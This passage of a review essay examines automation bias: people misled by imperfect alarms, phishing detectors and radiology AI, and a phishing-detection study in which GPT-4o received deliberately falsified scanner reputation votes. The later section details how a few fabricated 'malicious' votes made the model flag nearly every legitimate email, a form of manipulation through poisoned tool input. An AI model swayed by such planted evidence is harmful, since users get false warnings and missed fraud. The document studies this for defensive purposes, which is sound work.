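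However, the students with the false-alarm aid seem to have doubted its alarms but still let them influence many decisions. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, which suggests that they often looked at the gauge first.

This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with no aid, even before any alarm had sounded. False alarms had therefore damaged reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may reduce trust in the whole device. Frequent alerts may also be disruptive. Dixon and colleagues cite similar evidence from *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), in which eye tracking showed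 that high false-alarm rates drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

Not every experiment finds that false alarms are worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for aircraft on a collision course while doing a tracking task. Pilots were more accurate and tracked better with an alert that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each, although they complied with it less. The comparison is somewhat weak because the two alerts were tested in separate experiments.

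Schuler's meta-analysis supports the main part of Meyer's account. People more often followed an aid's alarms without checking when a larger share of those alarms were correct (regression coefficient 0.74), and relied more on its silence when a larger share of the silences were correct (0.89). They checked the aid more often when it performed worse.

Being able to check also changes how people respond to frequent false alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. When few alarms were real and participants could not check them, they ignored many. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They started ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Someone reading an email can always check the text, so people may ignore a poor phishing detector less often than they would a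 poor alarm in a busy control room. Still, SoS-VO's *Phishing for Billions*, a summary of research on security tools, reports that people become strongly sceptical of a program that repeatedly flags messages by mistake.

### The 70% estimate

Schuler describes a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon tried to find the point at which an unreliable aid becomes worse than none. They took 35 data points from 20 studies that let them compare people using an imperfect diagnostic aid with people doing the same task by hand, and fitted a regression of the aid's benefit or harm on its reliability. The benefit fell with reliability and reached zero at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people diagnosed problems less accurately with the aid than without it.

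A user who completely ignored a poor aid would do as well as someone without one, unless its alerts were distracting. So if people do worse with the aid, they are probably giving its advice more weight than it deserves. Wickens and Dixon also found that people with poor aids protected their performance on other tasks and did worse on the one the aid was meant to help with. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the reliability threshold at about 75%, note that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore it.

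The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because reliability accounted for just 41% of the variation between the data points. The type of error probably explains some of the rest. Both of the poor aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were 60% reliable, but only the students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than students without an aid.

Percentage correct, like accuracy, is also a misleading measure of reliability when the hazard is rare. The break-even point should be higher for people who are already good at the task, as in Skitka's simulator, where it was nearer 80%, judging by the figures. People judge about 75% of emails correctly by themselves, so a break-even point of around 70% is plausible for a phishing detector, but establishing it would take an experiment with several levels of reliability and an unaided group.

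People can also benefit little from an aid that is more reliable than they are. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and showed how certain it was. They did only about as well as the least efficient methods of combining two opinions would predict, and they used the aid's advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. They relied too little on a good aid (disuse), whereas the 70% estimate suggests that people rely too much on bad ones (misuse). Both would occur if people adjusted too little for an aid's quality. A driving study, *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), cites earlier evidence that users are insensitive to an aid's reliability when they have neither an accurate description of it nor feedback.

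### False warnings on honest email

Most of these experiments told people to look for phishing emails, but people usually open email to get their work done, and a warning interrupts them. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, studied this with 750 people who believed they were testing a new email program. The participants played an office worker, read 14 emails and tried the links. Clicking the link in either of the two phishing emails opened a warning that explained the danger, with a button to go back and a less prominent link to continue. One of the 12 genuine emails also triggered a warning.

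Each participant saw one of five sets of explanations. Experts wrote one set, and two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote two, one in each of two styles. Explanations in the first style named a suspicious feature of the email. Those in the second, called counterfactual, described what would have to be different for the email to count as safe. The data for the expert-written set came from an earlier experiment with the same procedure.

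Few people continued past the false warning. The click-through rate on the honest email was 9.78% with the experts' explanations and 14.43% with Llama's feature-based ones. Everyone who saw the warning had just clicked the link, so it made about 85% to 90% of them give up a harmless action. With Llama's explanations, people clicked through the false warning almost as often as the true ones (14.62%).

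Cau and colleagues consider a low click-through rate on the genuine email a bad result, because it means the warning did not help people recognise the system's mistake. They also write that counterfactual explanations "diminished false-positive rates", which is an improvement only if more people clicked through to the genuine link.

However, it was reasonable for participants to turn back. Two of the three warnings were correct, and opening a fraudulent page generally does much more harm than skipping a genuine one. Participants also lost nothing by going back, because the work was Alice's. A quick check would not have exposed the false warning, because its explanation was true. The link's text did not match its destination, as when a link reads "click here". Honest emails often contain such links, so the mismatch is weak evidence of phishing, but a reader would need to know that to dismiss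 the warning. The result is therefore better evidence of how persuasive a false warning can be than of over-trust.

Some models did not produce the false explanation. Cau and colleagues considered 13 models for the experiment and could not get Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.2 90B to produce any explanation for the honest email.

On the real phishing emails, the click-through rate was between 7% and 9% with Claude's feature-based explanations and about 14% with Llama's. The overall difference among the three sets of feature-based explanations was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but no two sets differed significantly. Cau and colleagues conclude that a model can replace human experts without making users less safe. Each person judged only two phishing emails, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the explanations are equally good.

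The experiment had no group that saw warnings without explanations. The earlier experiment did, and expert-written explanations cut the click-through rate on phishing from 20.8% to 11.8%. Explanations may well make false warnings more convincing too.

### A detector that is wrong every time

Chen's group tested no detector below 60% accuracy in the 510-person experiment, so we can only infer what people would do with one that is always wrong. Suppose someone judges 20 emails, half of them phishing, and would get 15 right alone. The detector flags all ten legitimate emails and clears all ten phishing ones.

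Without feedback, the detector can only lower this person's score. It disagrees with them on the 15 emails they would have judged correctly and agrees with them on the five they would have got wrong. If they defer to it in a third of the disagreements, close to the 35% of false alarms that students accepted in the gauge experiment, they get ten answers right. If they defer in two-thirds, close to the 65% of wrong directions that Skitka's students followed, they get five right. They may also become more confident about their five mistakes, because the detector seems to confirm them.

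An attentive reader might still notice that something is wrong. If the detector were right 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the reader's, the two would disagree on about six emails out of 20, so 15 disagreements would be suspicious. But the reader could just as easily conclude that they are bad at spotting phishing. They may not notice the disagreements if they see each verdict before forming an opinion, and someone who judges only one email cannot count disagreements.

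Feedback should change the outcome quickly. A user might start out 99% sure that the detector is right 90% of the time, with a 1% chance that it is always wrong. Each error they see is ten times as likely if the detector is always wrong as if it is right 90% of the time. After three errors in a row, the odds are about ten to one that it is always wrong.

People would probably take longer. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) in which people classified vessels with an aid that was 60% or 90% reliable. They learned from experience how much to use it, but adjusted slowly. Over 20 emails with feedback, most people would presumably learn to ignore a detector that was never right and return to about 75% correct.

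They could do better still by reversing every verdict, which would give them a perfect score, but it is less clear that they would think of it. A person who sees a detector fail repeatedly may conclude that it is broken and its output is random, in which case ignoring it is the right response. To reverse its verdicts, they would have to believe that it will consistently give the wrong one.

Outside the laboratory, feedback also depends more on which kind of error the detector makes. Someone who deletes an email because of a false warning may never find out that it was legitimate, while someone who trusts a false all-clear may learn of the mistake when their bank contacts them about fraud. People would then come to doubt the detector's all-clears long before they doubted its warnings.

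## Radiologists shown wrong AI suggestions

Most people in the phishing experiments had no special training in spotting fraud. Radiologists train for years to make the same judgements as the AI aid, so studies of them better test whether expertise protects people from wrong advice.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with help from a supposed AI system. The researchers simulated the system, which let them decide when it would be wrong.

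For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and the radiologist then chose one. Category 1 means nothing is abnormal, 2 means a finding is harmless, and 3 means a finding is probably harmless but needs an early follow-up scan. Categories 4 and 5 mean a finding is suspicious enough to need a biopsy. Rating a 3 as a 4 can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and rating a 4 as a 3 can delay a diagnosis.

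The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the accuracy figures with the readers' average mammography experience, which comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
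|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

No radiologist read the mammograms without the AI, so the first accuracy column doesn't show how well they would do alone. The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

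*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. Its ten trainee radiologists, working alone, chose exactly the same category as experts in 46.6% of readings. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers were about as good, the right suggestions helped them slightly more than the wrong ones hurt them. But the two studies used different images, so this is only a guess.

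The inexperienced readers may also have been reasonable to trust the system. Anyone who copied all of the last 40 suggestions would have got 70% right. If the accuracy figures in the table hold for those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by always following the AI. They seem to have sensed this, since they gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own ratings a 2.

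Hospitals would also be likely to use a much more accurate aid than one that is wrong 30% of the time. Such an aid would mislead radiologists less often, but they might be less watchful when it did, as people were in Parasuraman's simulation when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

### The same readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included the unaided reading that Dratsch's experiment lacked. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers used the tool's own errors, deliberately including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 cancer-free cases on which it had marked something.

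The readers were experienced professionals, but on the cancers that the tool missed, its false all-clears reduced their median sensitivity (recall) from 71% when they read alone to 39%.

The tool's false alarms reduced readers' mistakes rather than adding to them. Median specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. These marks count as false alarms because the tool displays anything that scores 10 or more, but a score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who were already worried.

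Both changes could also have occurred because the readers were less inclined to call anything suspicious the second time. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the fall in sensitivity came from the tool.

Eye tracking gives some support to Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it. The fixation rate fell by only about 6%, though, while sensitivity fell by almost half, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

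These findings do not show that AI makes screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Taib's set of cases was unusual because the tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

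### Students and radiographers changing their minds

Researchers can observe when people switch answers if those people commit to an answer before seeing the aid's. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them.

Each participant assessed three examinations of patients' arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first said whether they saw anything abnormal, then viewed a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then received its yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory images, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57%).

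After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, and radiographers 19.3%. On examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. On examinations the AI got right, students' accuracy rose from 44.3% to 57.3% and radiographers' from 50.5% to 65.2%. The radiographers switched less often but gained at least as much from correct advice, which suggests they were better at choosing when to switch. The evidence is weak, because neither the difference in accuracy between the groups nor the harm from wrong advice was statistically significant.

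Overall, the poor AI raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.6%, even though its reliability was well below 70%, the level below which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid stops helping. The participants were not very accurate without it, perhaps because many viewed the X-rays on their phones. They had also done worse alone on the examinations the AI got right than on those it got wrong, so it tended to be right where they needed help.

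Trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Nobody had told them the correct diagnoses, so they apparently came to doubt the AI because its suggestions conflicted with what they saw in the images.

### Judging correctly and acting on the wrong estimate

Radiologists decide both what a finding is and what to do about it, and a wrong suggestion might affect one decision more than the other. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) scored the two decisions separately.

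The researchers used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional cases, which two breast radiologists checked and edited. Five were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. The cases described the findings in words, without images, and each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the experts' view and one with an estimate that was deliberately wrong. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points.

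Twenty radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, judged all 15 cases. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident saw only one version of each case, assigned at random.

| Residents | Category correct, right estimate | Category correct, wrong estimate | Management correct, right estimate | Management correct, wrong estimate |
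|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' choice of management worsened most. On malignant cases, they chose correctly 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimates fell from 4 out of 5 for right ones to 3 for wrong ones. Among advanced residents, it fell from 5 to 1.

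Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also compared residents' category and management decisions within the same case. When residents categorized a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose management that fitted the estimate 19.4% of the time. They reportedly chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers conclude that trainees often classify findings independently but defer to the AI on management.

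However, the 4.3% does not fit the published totals. Residents gave 150 answers with a wrong estimate, of which 93 had the right category and 101 the right management. If 18 of the 93 (19.4%) had the wrong management, then 75 answers were right on both counts. The other 26 correct management choices, 17% of all the answers, must have come with a wrong category. They outnumber the 18 answers with the right category but the wrong management, which the researchers emphasise.

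It is also unclear whether the residents in those 18 cases changed their minds, because they gave no answer before seeing the estimate. Residents chose the wrong management 16% of the time even when the estimate was right, so some of the 18 may be ordinary mistakes rather than the human equivalent of a language model that judges correctly and then defers. The larger fall in management accuracy among early-stage residents is better evidence that wrong estimates affected their decisions.

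### More confidence in the same rating

An aid can also affect people who keep their original answer. In Cîrlig's study, ten residents rated 223 breasts from 112 examinations and stated their confidence in each rating from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw their earlier answers alongside the output of a commercial AI system and could revise either the rating or the confidence.

The residents changed the rating in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%, raising it 372 times and lowering it 57 times. In 325 readings (14.6%), they changed only their confidence. They were much more likely to change the rating when they had been unsure, doing so in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2 but only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5.

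It is reasonable for readers to become more confident when the AI agrees with them, but they should also become less confident when it disagrees. If their confidence was well judged to begin with and they keep the same answers, these changes should roughly cancel out on average. The residents' average confidence instead rose from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5, while their exact agreement with the experts barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. They had either been too cautious at first or become too confident, and it is hard to tell which because the confidence ratings are not probabilities.

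When residents changed only their confidence, they gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason 83.4% of the time. This may not reflect automation bias, because the only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding, or "other/unclear". None of these clearly described a resident who was reassured that the AI agreed.

The AI also did some good, as 131 of the 216 changed ratings moved closer to the experts' category. Residents identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts had put in category 4 or 5, up from 72.0%. Because the experiment had no second reading without AI, it cannot show how much of the increase came from seeing the same images twice. It also included no planted errors, so it cannot show how much confidence a wrong suggestion adds.

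### How far expertise protects

Two more experiments compared readers with different levels of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features of the arteries as possible aneurysms (dangerous bulges in a blood vessel). In the other, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category.

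Experience helped in every comparison, but by very different amounts.

| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7%, 19.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct management with a right estimate, then with a wrong one | 77.3%, 45.3% | 90.7%, 89.3% |
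| Rainey and colleagues | Correct verdicts before a wrong diagnosis, then after it | 59.0%, 49.4% | 68.6%, 64.3% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scans rated unremarkable without a false alarm, then with one | 63.3%, 23.3% | 63.3%, 63.3% |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Pesapane's experiment) | Wrong suggestions followed | 41.7% | 30.0% |

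The wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the most experienced readers in two of the experiments, where the evidence against the AI was easy to find. In one, advanced residents read written findings, and the AI's wrong estimates were far from the right ones. In the other, the false alarms on the brain scans pointed to particular arteries, which an expert could examine and recognise as harmless. In Pesapane's experiment, the wrong suggestions were off by only one category, and even the most experienced radiologists followed almost a third of them.

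Experience may therefore help most when readers are already looking at the evidence that contradicts the aid, and less when they have to search for it. The screening readers who overlooked cancers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues fit this pattern, since the tool gave them no reason to look at the tumour. But nobody has tested this directly, and the groups were small. Pesapane's study had only two radiologists at each level of experience.

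### Whether explanations help

Pesapane's experiment provides the best evidence that explanations can help. When the AI's suggestion came first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong ones (65 of 180). When they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, they followed 17.8% (32 of 180). The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement. Every radiologist read the mammograms first without the AI, then with it, and finally with the heatmaps, by which point they had seen each image twice and had some experience of the AI's mistakes. The adjusted analysis also implies a smaller improvement, from 36% to about 24%. And if the heatmaps came from the unaltered AI, they may have conflicted with the false category in a way that would not happen when an AI makes a genuine mistake.

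Other results suggest that heatmaps may not help. The system in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also displayed a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but wrong suggestions still greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. In the radiography experiment, accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmaps, then rose to 72% once they also had the AI's diagnosis. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, concludes that heatmaps are largely ineffective against automation bias and may make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Pesapane himself warns, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

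Training doctors in AI literacy does not fully solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had this training.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they see the AI's, but in his experiment this made little difference by itself. When the AI's suggestion came second, radiologists abandoned a correct first reading for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases. When it came first, they followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because cases where the first reading was already wrong could not count towards the 33.9%. But the radiologists who switched had looked at the image and reached the right answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, so a failure to look cannot explain their mistakes.

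## GPT-4o judging phishing emails with false reputation data

Desolda and colleagues tested GPT-4o as part of APOLLO, their tool for detecting phishing emails and explaining the danger to users. The model received an email and a report on its link in the same prompt, so it did not have to search for the evidence on either side. The radiologists who abandoned a correct first reading were in a similar position, since they had both the image and the AI's suggestion in front of them. OpenAI has since replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the test, so the results may not hold for current models.

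### What the model received

APOLLO first breaks an email into headers, subject and body and removes the formatting. It then takes the first link and looks up the website's name on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from about 90 security scanners. The report lists how many scanners rated the site harmless, how many rated it malicious, and how many gave no rating ("undetected"). APOLLO also looks up the country where the site's server is.

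The prompt describes GPT-4o as an expert in cybersecurity and explains what the three numbers count. It does not indicate how reliable the scanners are or how much weight they deserve. GPT-4o has to return a label (phishing or legitimate), a probability from 0% to 100% that the email is phishing, a list of any persuasion techniques in the text, and three to five features that explain the verdict. Because the label and probability come first, the model commits to both before writing any reasons.

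Desolda and colleagues used 2,000 phishing emails and 2,000 legitimate ones from three public collections. Every email had at least one link, and most were more than ten years old. VirusTotal now recognises nearly all of the old phishing links, so real reports would not have resembled what a user sees during an attack. The researchers instead made up the vote counts, keeping them within the range VirusTotal had returned for these links and for 4,000 more from PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites.

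The test had ten conditions. In one, GPT-4o had no report, and in another, every email came with an uninformative report of 28 undetected votes. The votes were correct in four conditions and wrong in the other four, where every legitimate email was rated malicious and every phishing email harmless. A site rated malicious had 6, 12, 19 or 25 malicious votes and no harmless ones, and a site rated harmless had 22, 43, 65 or 87 harmless votes and no malicious ones. As the ratings got stronger, the number of undetected votes fell from 21 to zero.

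| Reputation data | Honest flagged (of 2,000) | Phishing flagged (of 2,000) | Precision | Recall | Log-loss | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 1,970 | 0.964 | 0.985 | 0.113 | 0.994 |
| Uninformative | 5 | 1,802 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.279 | 0.981 |
| Correct, weakest | 4 | 2,000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.804 | 0.962 |
| Correct, second | 4 | 2,000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| Correct, third | 4 | 2,000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 0.992 |
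| Correct, strongest | 4 | 2,000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.997 |
| Wrong, weakest | 2,000 | 1,795 | 0.473 | 0.898 | 1.663 | 0.356 |
| Wrong, second | 2,000 | 1,775 | 0.470 | 0.888 | 1.911 | 0.336 |
| Wrong, third | 2,000 | 1,790 | 0.472 | 0.895 | 4.686 | 0.267 |
| Wrong, strongest | 2,000 | 1,798 | 0.473 | 0.899 | 15.230 | 0.027 |

The two columns of counts follow from the published ratios and totals. Without reputation data, for example, a recall of 0.985 means GPT-4o caught 1,970 phishing emails and missed 30. It made 104 mistakes in all, so the other 74 were legitimate emails it flagged. The counts could be off by one or two because the ratios are rounded.

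Desolda and colleagues repeated the condition without data five times, and the number of mistakes ranged only from 91 to 110. They ran the other conditions once each, but most of the differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

### An empty report

The uninformative report nearly doubled GPT-4o's mistakes, from 104 to 203, because the model classified far more emails as legitimate. Missed phishing emails rose from 30 to 198, while legitimate emails wrongly flagged as phishing fell from 74 to 5. The model seems to have treated the absence of malicious votes as evidence of safety, although no scanner had rated the link harmless either.

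The report changed GPT-4o's threshold for calling an email phishing more than its ability to distinguish phishing from legitimate emails. Calculated from the labels, d′ was about 4.0 without data and 4.1 with the empty report. The probabilities did get worse, with ROC AUC falling from 0.994 to 0.981 and log-loss more than doubling.

The harm from such a shift depends on how common phishing is. Suppose a missed phishing email does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. On the test set, where half the emails were phishing, the empty report makes the total harm almost six times as large. Now suppose that only 200 of 10,000 emails are phishing and the error rates stay the same. Without data, GPT-4o would flag about 363 honest emails and miss 3 phishing ones. With the empty report, it would flag about 25 honest emails and miss 20 phishing ones. The total harm would be practically the same, but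 the number of mistakes would fall from about 366 to about 44. The drop in accuracy that Desolda and colleagues report is therefore partly a result of the high proportion of phishing emails in their test set.

The empty votes also may not have caused the whole shift, because every condition with data included the real location of the site's server. Desolda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two additions separately. A run with the location alone would have shown how much it contributed. Some of the old phishing sites may also have moved or changed owners since the emails went out, which would make their current location misleading.

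Desolda and colleagues recommend leaving VirusTotal's numbers out of the prompt until enough scanners have rated the link. This is sensible advice for their prompt, because the model can't tell from it whether scanners found nothing wrong with a link or have barely examined it.

### False votes

When given false reputation data, GPT-4o flagged all, or all but one or two, of the legitimate emails as phishing. It had correctly cleared 1,926 of them without reputation data, and six "malicious" votes were enough to reverse all of those verdicts. The students in the gauge experiment accepted only 35% of their aid's false alarms.

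False all-clears had a much smaller effect. GPT-4o missed between 202 and 225 of the phishing emails that came with harmless votes, compared with 198 when the report was empty. Raising the number of harmless votes from 22 to 87 made no difference. Most of the drop in recall therefore came from the report having no malicious votes, whether or not it had harmless ones.

Putting the nine conditions with reports together, correct and incorrect alike, shows how simple the pattern is:

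| Votes in the report | Honest emails flagged | Phishing emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 malicious | practically all of 8,000 | 8,000 of 8,000 |
| No malicious | 21 of 10,000 | 8,960 of 10,000 |

GPT-4o's labels fit a two-step rule. It flagged any email whose report contained malicious votes and judged the rest by their text, with a somewhat higher threshold for flagging than it used without a report. This rule also explains its near-perfect scores with correct data, where following the votes on phishing emails always gave the right answer.

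Desolda and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, writing that GPT-4o "adopts a cautious approach by default" and is robust to wrong information because it still detects most phishing emails. It was cautious in one respect, since malicious votes overrode an innocent text while harmless votes rarely overrode a suspicious one. But the empty report made it less cautious, and missed phishing emails rose from 30 to about 200 in every wrong condition.

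Recall of 0.90 is also poor evidence of robustness when a model flags about 95% of all emails. With the strongest false votes, GPT-4o flagged every honest email and 90% of the phishing ones, clearing only the other 202 phishing emails. A flagged email was therefore slightly less likely to be phishing than one picked at random. Flagging every email without reading it would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, both higher than GPT-4o's.

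It is reasonable to treat harmless and malicious votes differently, though, because APOLLO looks up only the site name in an email's first link. A phishing email may link to the real company's home page before it links to the fake one, and criminals often put fraudulent pages on otherwise respectable sites. One of the three email collections consists of "Nigerian" advance-fee scams, where the sender usually wants a reply rather than a click. A malicious rating is therefore strong evidence against an email, while a harmless one does little to show that the email is safe. Liu and Gao found the opposite asymmetry when models reviewed code, so language models are not always cautious in this way.

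In normal use, APOLLO would pass these mistakes on to users, because it turns each phishing verdict into a warning. Desolda and colleagues surveyed 20 people about four such warnings, one of them about a genuine email from Facebook. GPT-4 Turbo, which they used for this part, had classified that email as genuine, so they had to instruct it to write a warning anyway. Participants rated their trust in that warning at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 4.05 to 4.25 for the three correct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed something was wrong, but the differences were not significant and 3.8 is a fairly high score. False votes could lead a model to write such a warning without that instruction.

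### Labels and probabilities

The labels stayed the same, but log-loss rose from 1.66 with the weakest false votes to 15.23 with the strongest. Desolda and colleagues conclude that stronger false votes made GPT-4o increasingly confident in wrong answers. But log-loss is an average over all the emails, including about 1,800 phishing emails that the model labelled correctly, so it doesn't show which emails had the bad probabilities.

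The average of 15.23 also depends partly on the software. An answer that assigns the truth a 1% probability has a penalty of 4.61. The average is more than three times that, so many answers must have assigned the truth a probability of zero, by giving a phishing email a 0% chance of being phishing or a legitimate one a 100% chance. The penalty for such an answer is strictly infinite, but standard software replaces the zero with a tiny number, often about 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the penalty about 35.

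If Desolda and colleagues used software of this kind and GPT-4o answered in whole percentages, between about 34% and 44% of all emails got a completely wrong probability. With the second-strongest false votes, at most 14% did. The jump in log-loss between these two conditions therefore mainly reflects how many answers were exactly 0% or 100%. The strongest reports were the only ones with no undetected votes, and this unanimity may have led the model to give such answers.

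The completely wrong probabilities may have belonged mainly to honest emails that GPT-4o labelled as phishing and rated 100% likely to be phishing because 25 scanners had classified them as malicious. That would support the claim of growing confidence in wrong answers. Or they may have belonged mainly to phishing emails that GPT-4o labelled correctly but rated 0% likely to be phishing because 87 scanners had classified them as harmless. In that case, the label and the probability would contradict each other, and much of the rise in log-loss would have come from correctly labelled emails.

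The ROC AUC of 0.027 shows that GPT-4o's phishing probabilities followed the false votes, but it does not establish the second explanation, because the probabilities could still have matched the labels. A phishing email almost never had a higher probability than an honest one, even though GPT-4o labelled 90% of the phishing emails as phishing. Both can be true because ROC AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the model had rated every honest email at 100% and every phishing email at 90%, the ROC AUC would be zero, and a label of phishing would still match every probability.

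For some emails with correct data, however, GPT-4o's label must have contradicted its probability. With the weakest correct votes, it made only four labelling errors. If every label had matched its probability, each of the other 3,996 emails would have had a probability of at least 50% on the true answer, and a penalty of at most 0.69. Even if the four errors had each received the maximum penalty of about 35, the average would have been at most about 0.73. The actual average was 0.804, and with the second-weakest correct votes it was 0.753.

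About 75 emails with completely wrong probabilities, under 2% of the set, would be enough to explain both the log-loss of 0.804 and the ROC AUC of 0.962 in the first of these conditions. This shows that labels and probabilities could disagree, but it is not evidence that they did for most of the phishing emails in the strongest wrong condition.

One possible cause is that GPT-4o sometimes stated its confidence in its own label instead of the probability of phishing. If it was sure an email was legitimate, it would then label it legitimate but give a probability of 100%. Errors in processing the answers could also be a cause. For the five repetitions without data, the reported statistics imply that Desolda and colleagues had 19,878 usable probabilities rather than 20,000, so about 122 answers seem to have lacked one.

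The disagreement matters to anyone building a filter on the model's output. A filter that used the labels would catch about 90% of the phishing emails in the strongest wrong condition. A filter that flagged every email with a probability above 50% might catch as many, or it might miss most of them. Desolda and colleagues published the label and probability for every email, so counting the phishing emails with a "phishing" label and a probability below 50% would show which.

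Their analysis of the probabilities does not settle it, because they tested whether the average probability over all emails differed between conditions. In a set that is half phishing, swapping the probabilities of the phishing and legitimate emails would make nearly every answer wrong without changing the average. They also suggest that an email program could use log-loss to decide whether the model is sure of a verdict, but calculating log-loss requires knowing the right answer. The program could use only the model's stated probability, and when the votes were false, the most extreme probabilities were the least reliable.

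Correct votes did not make GPT-4o's probabilities better than those it gave without reputation data. Log-loss was 0.136 with the strongest correct votes and between 0.103 and 0.133 in the five runs without the data.

### How often real scanners are wrong

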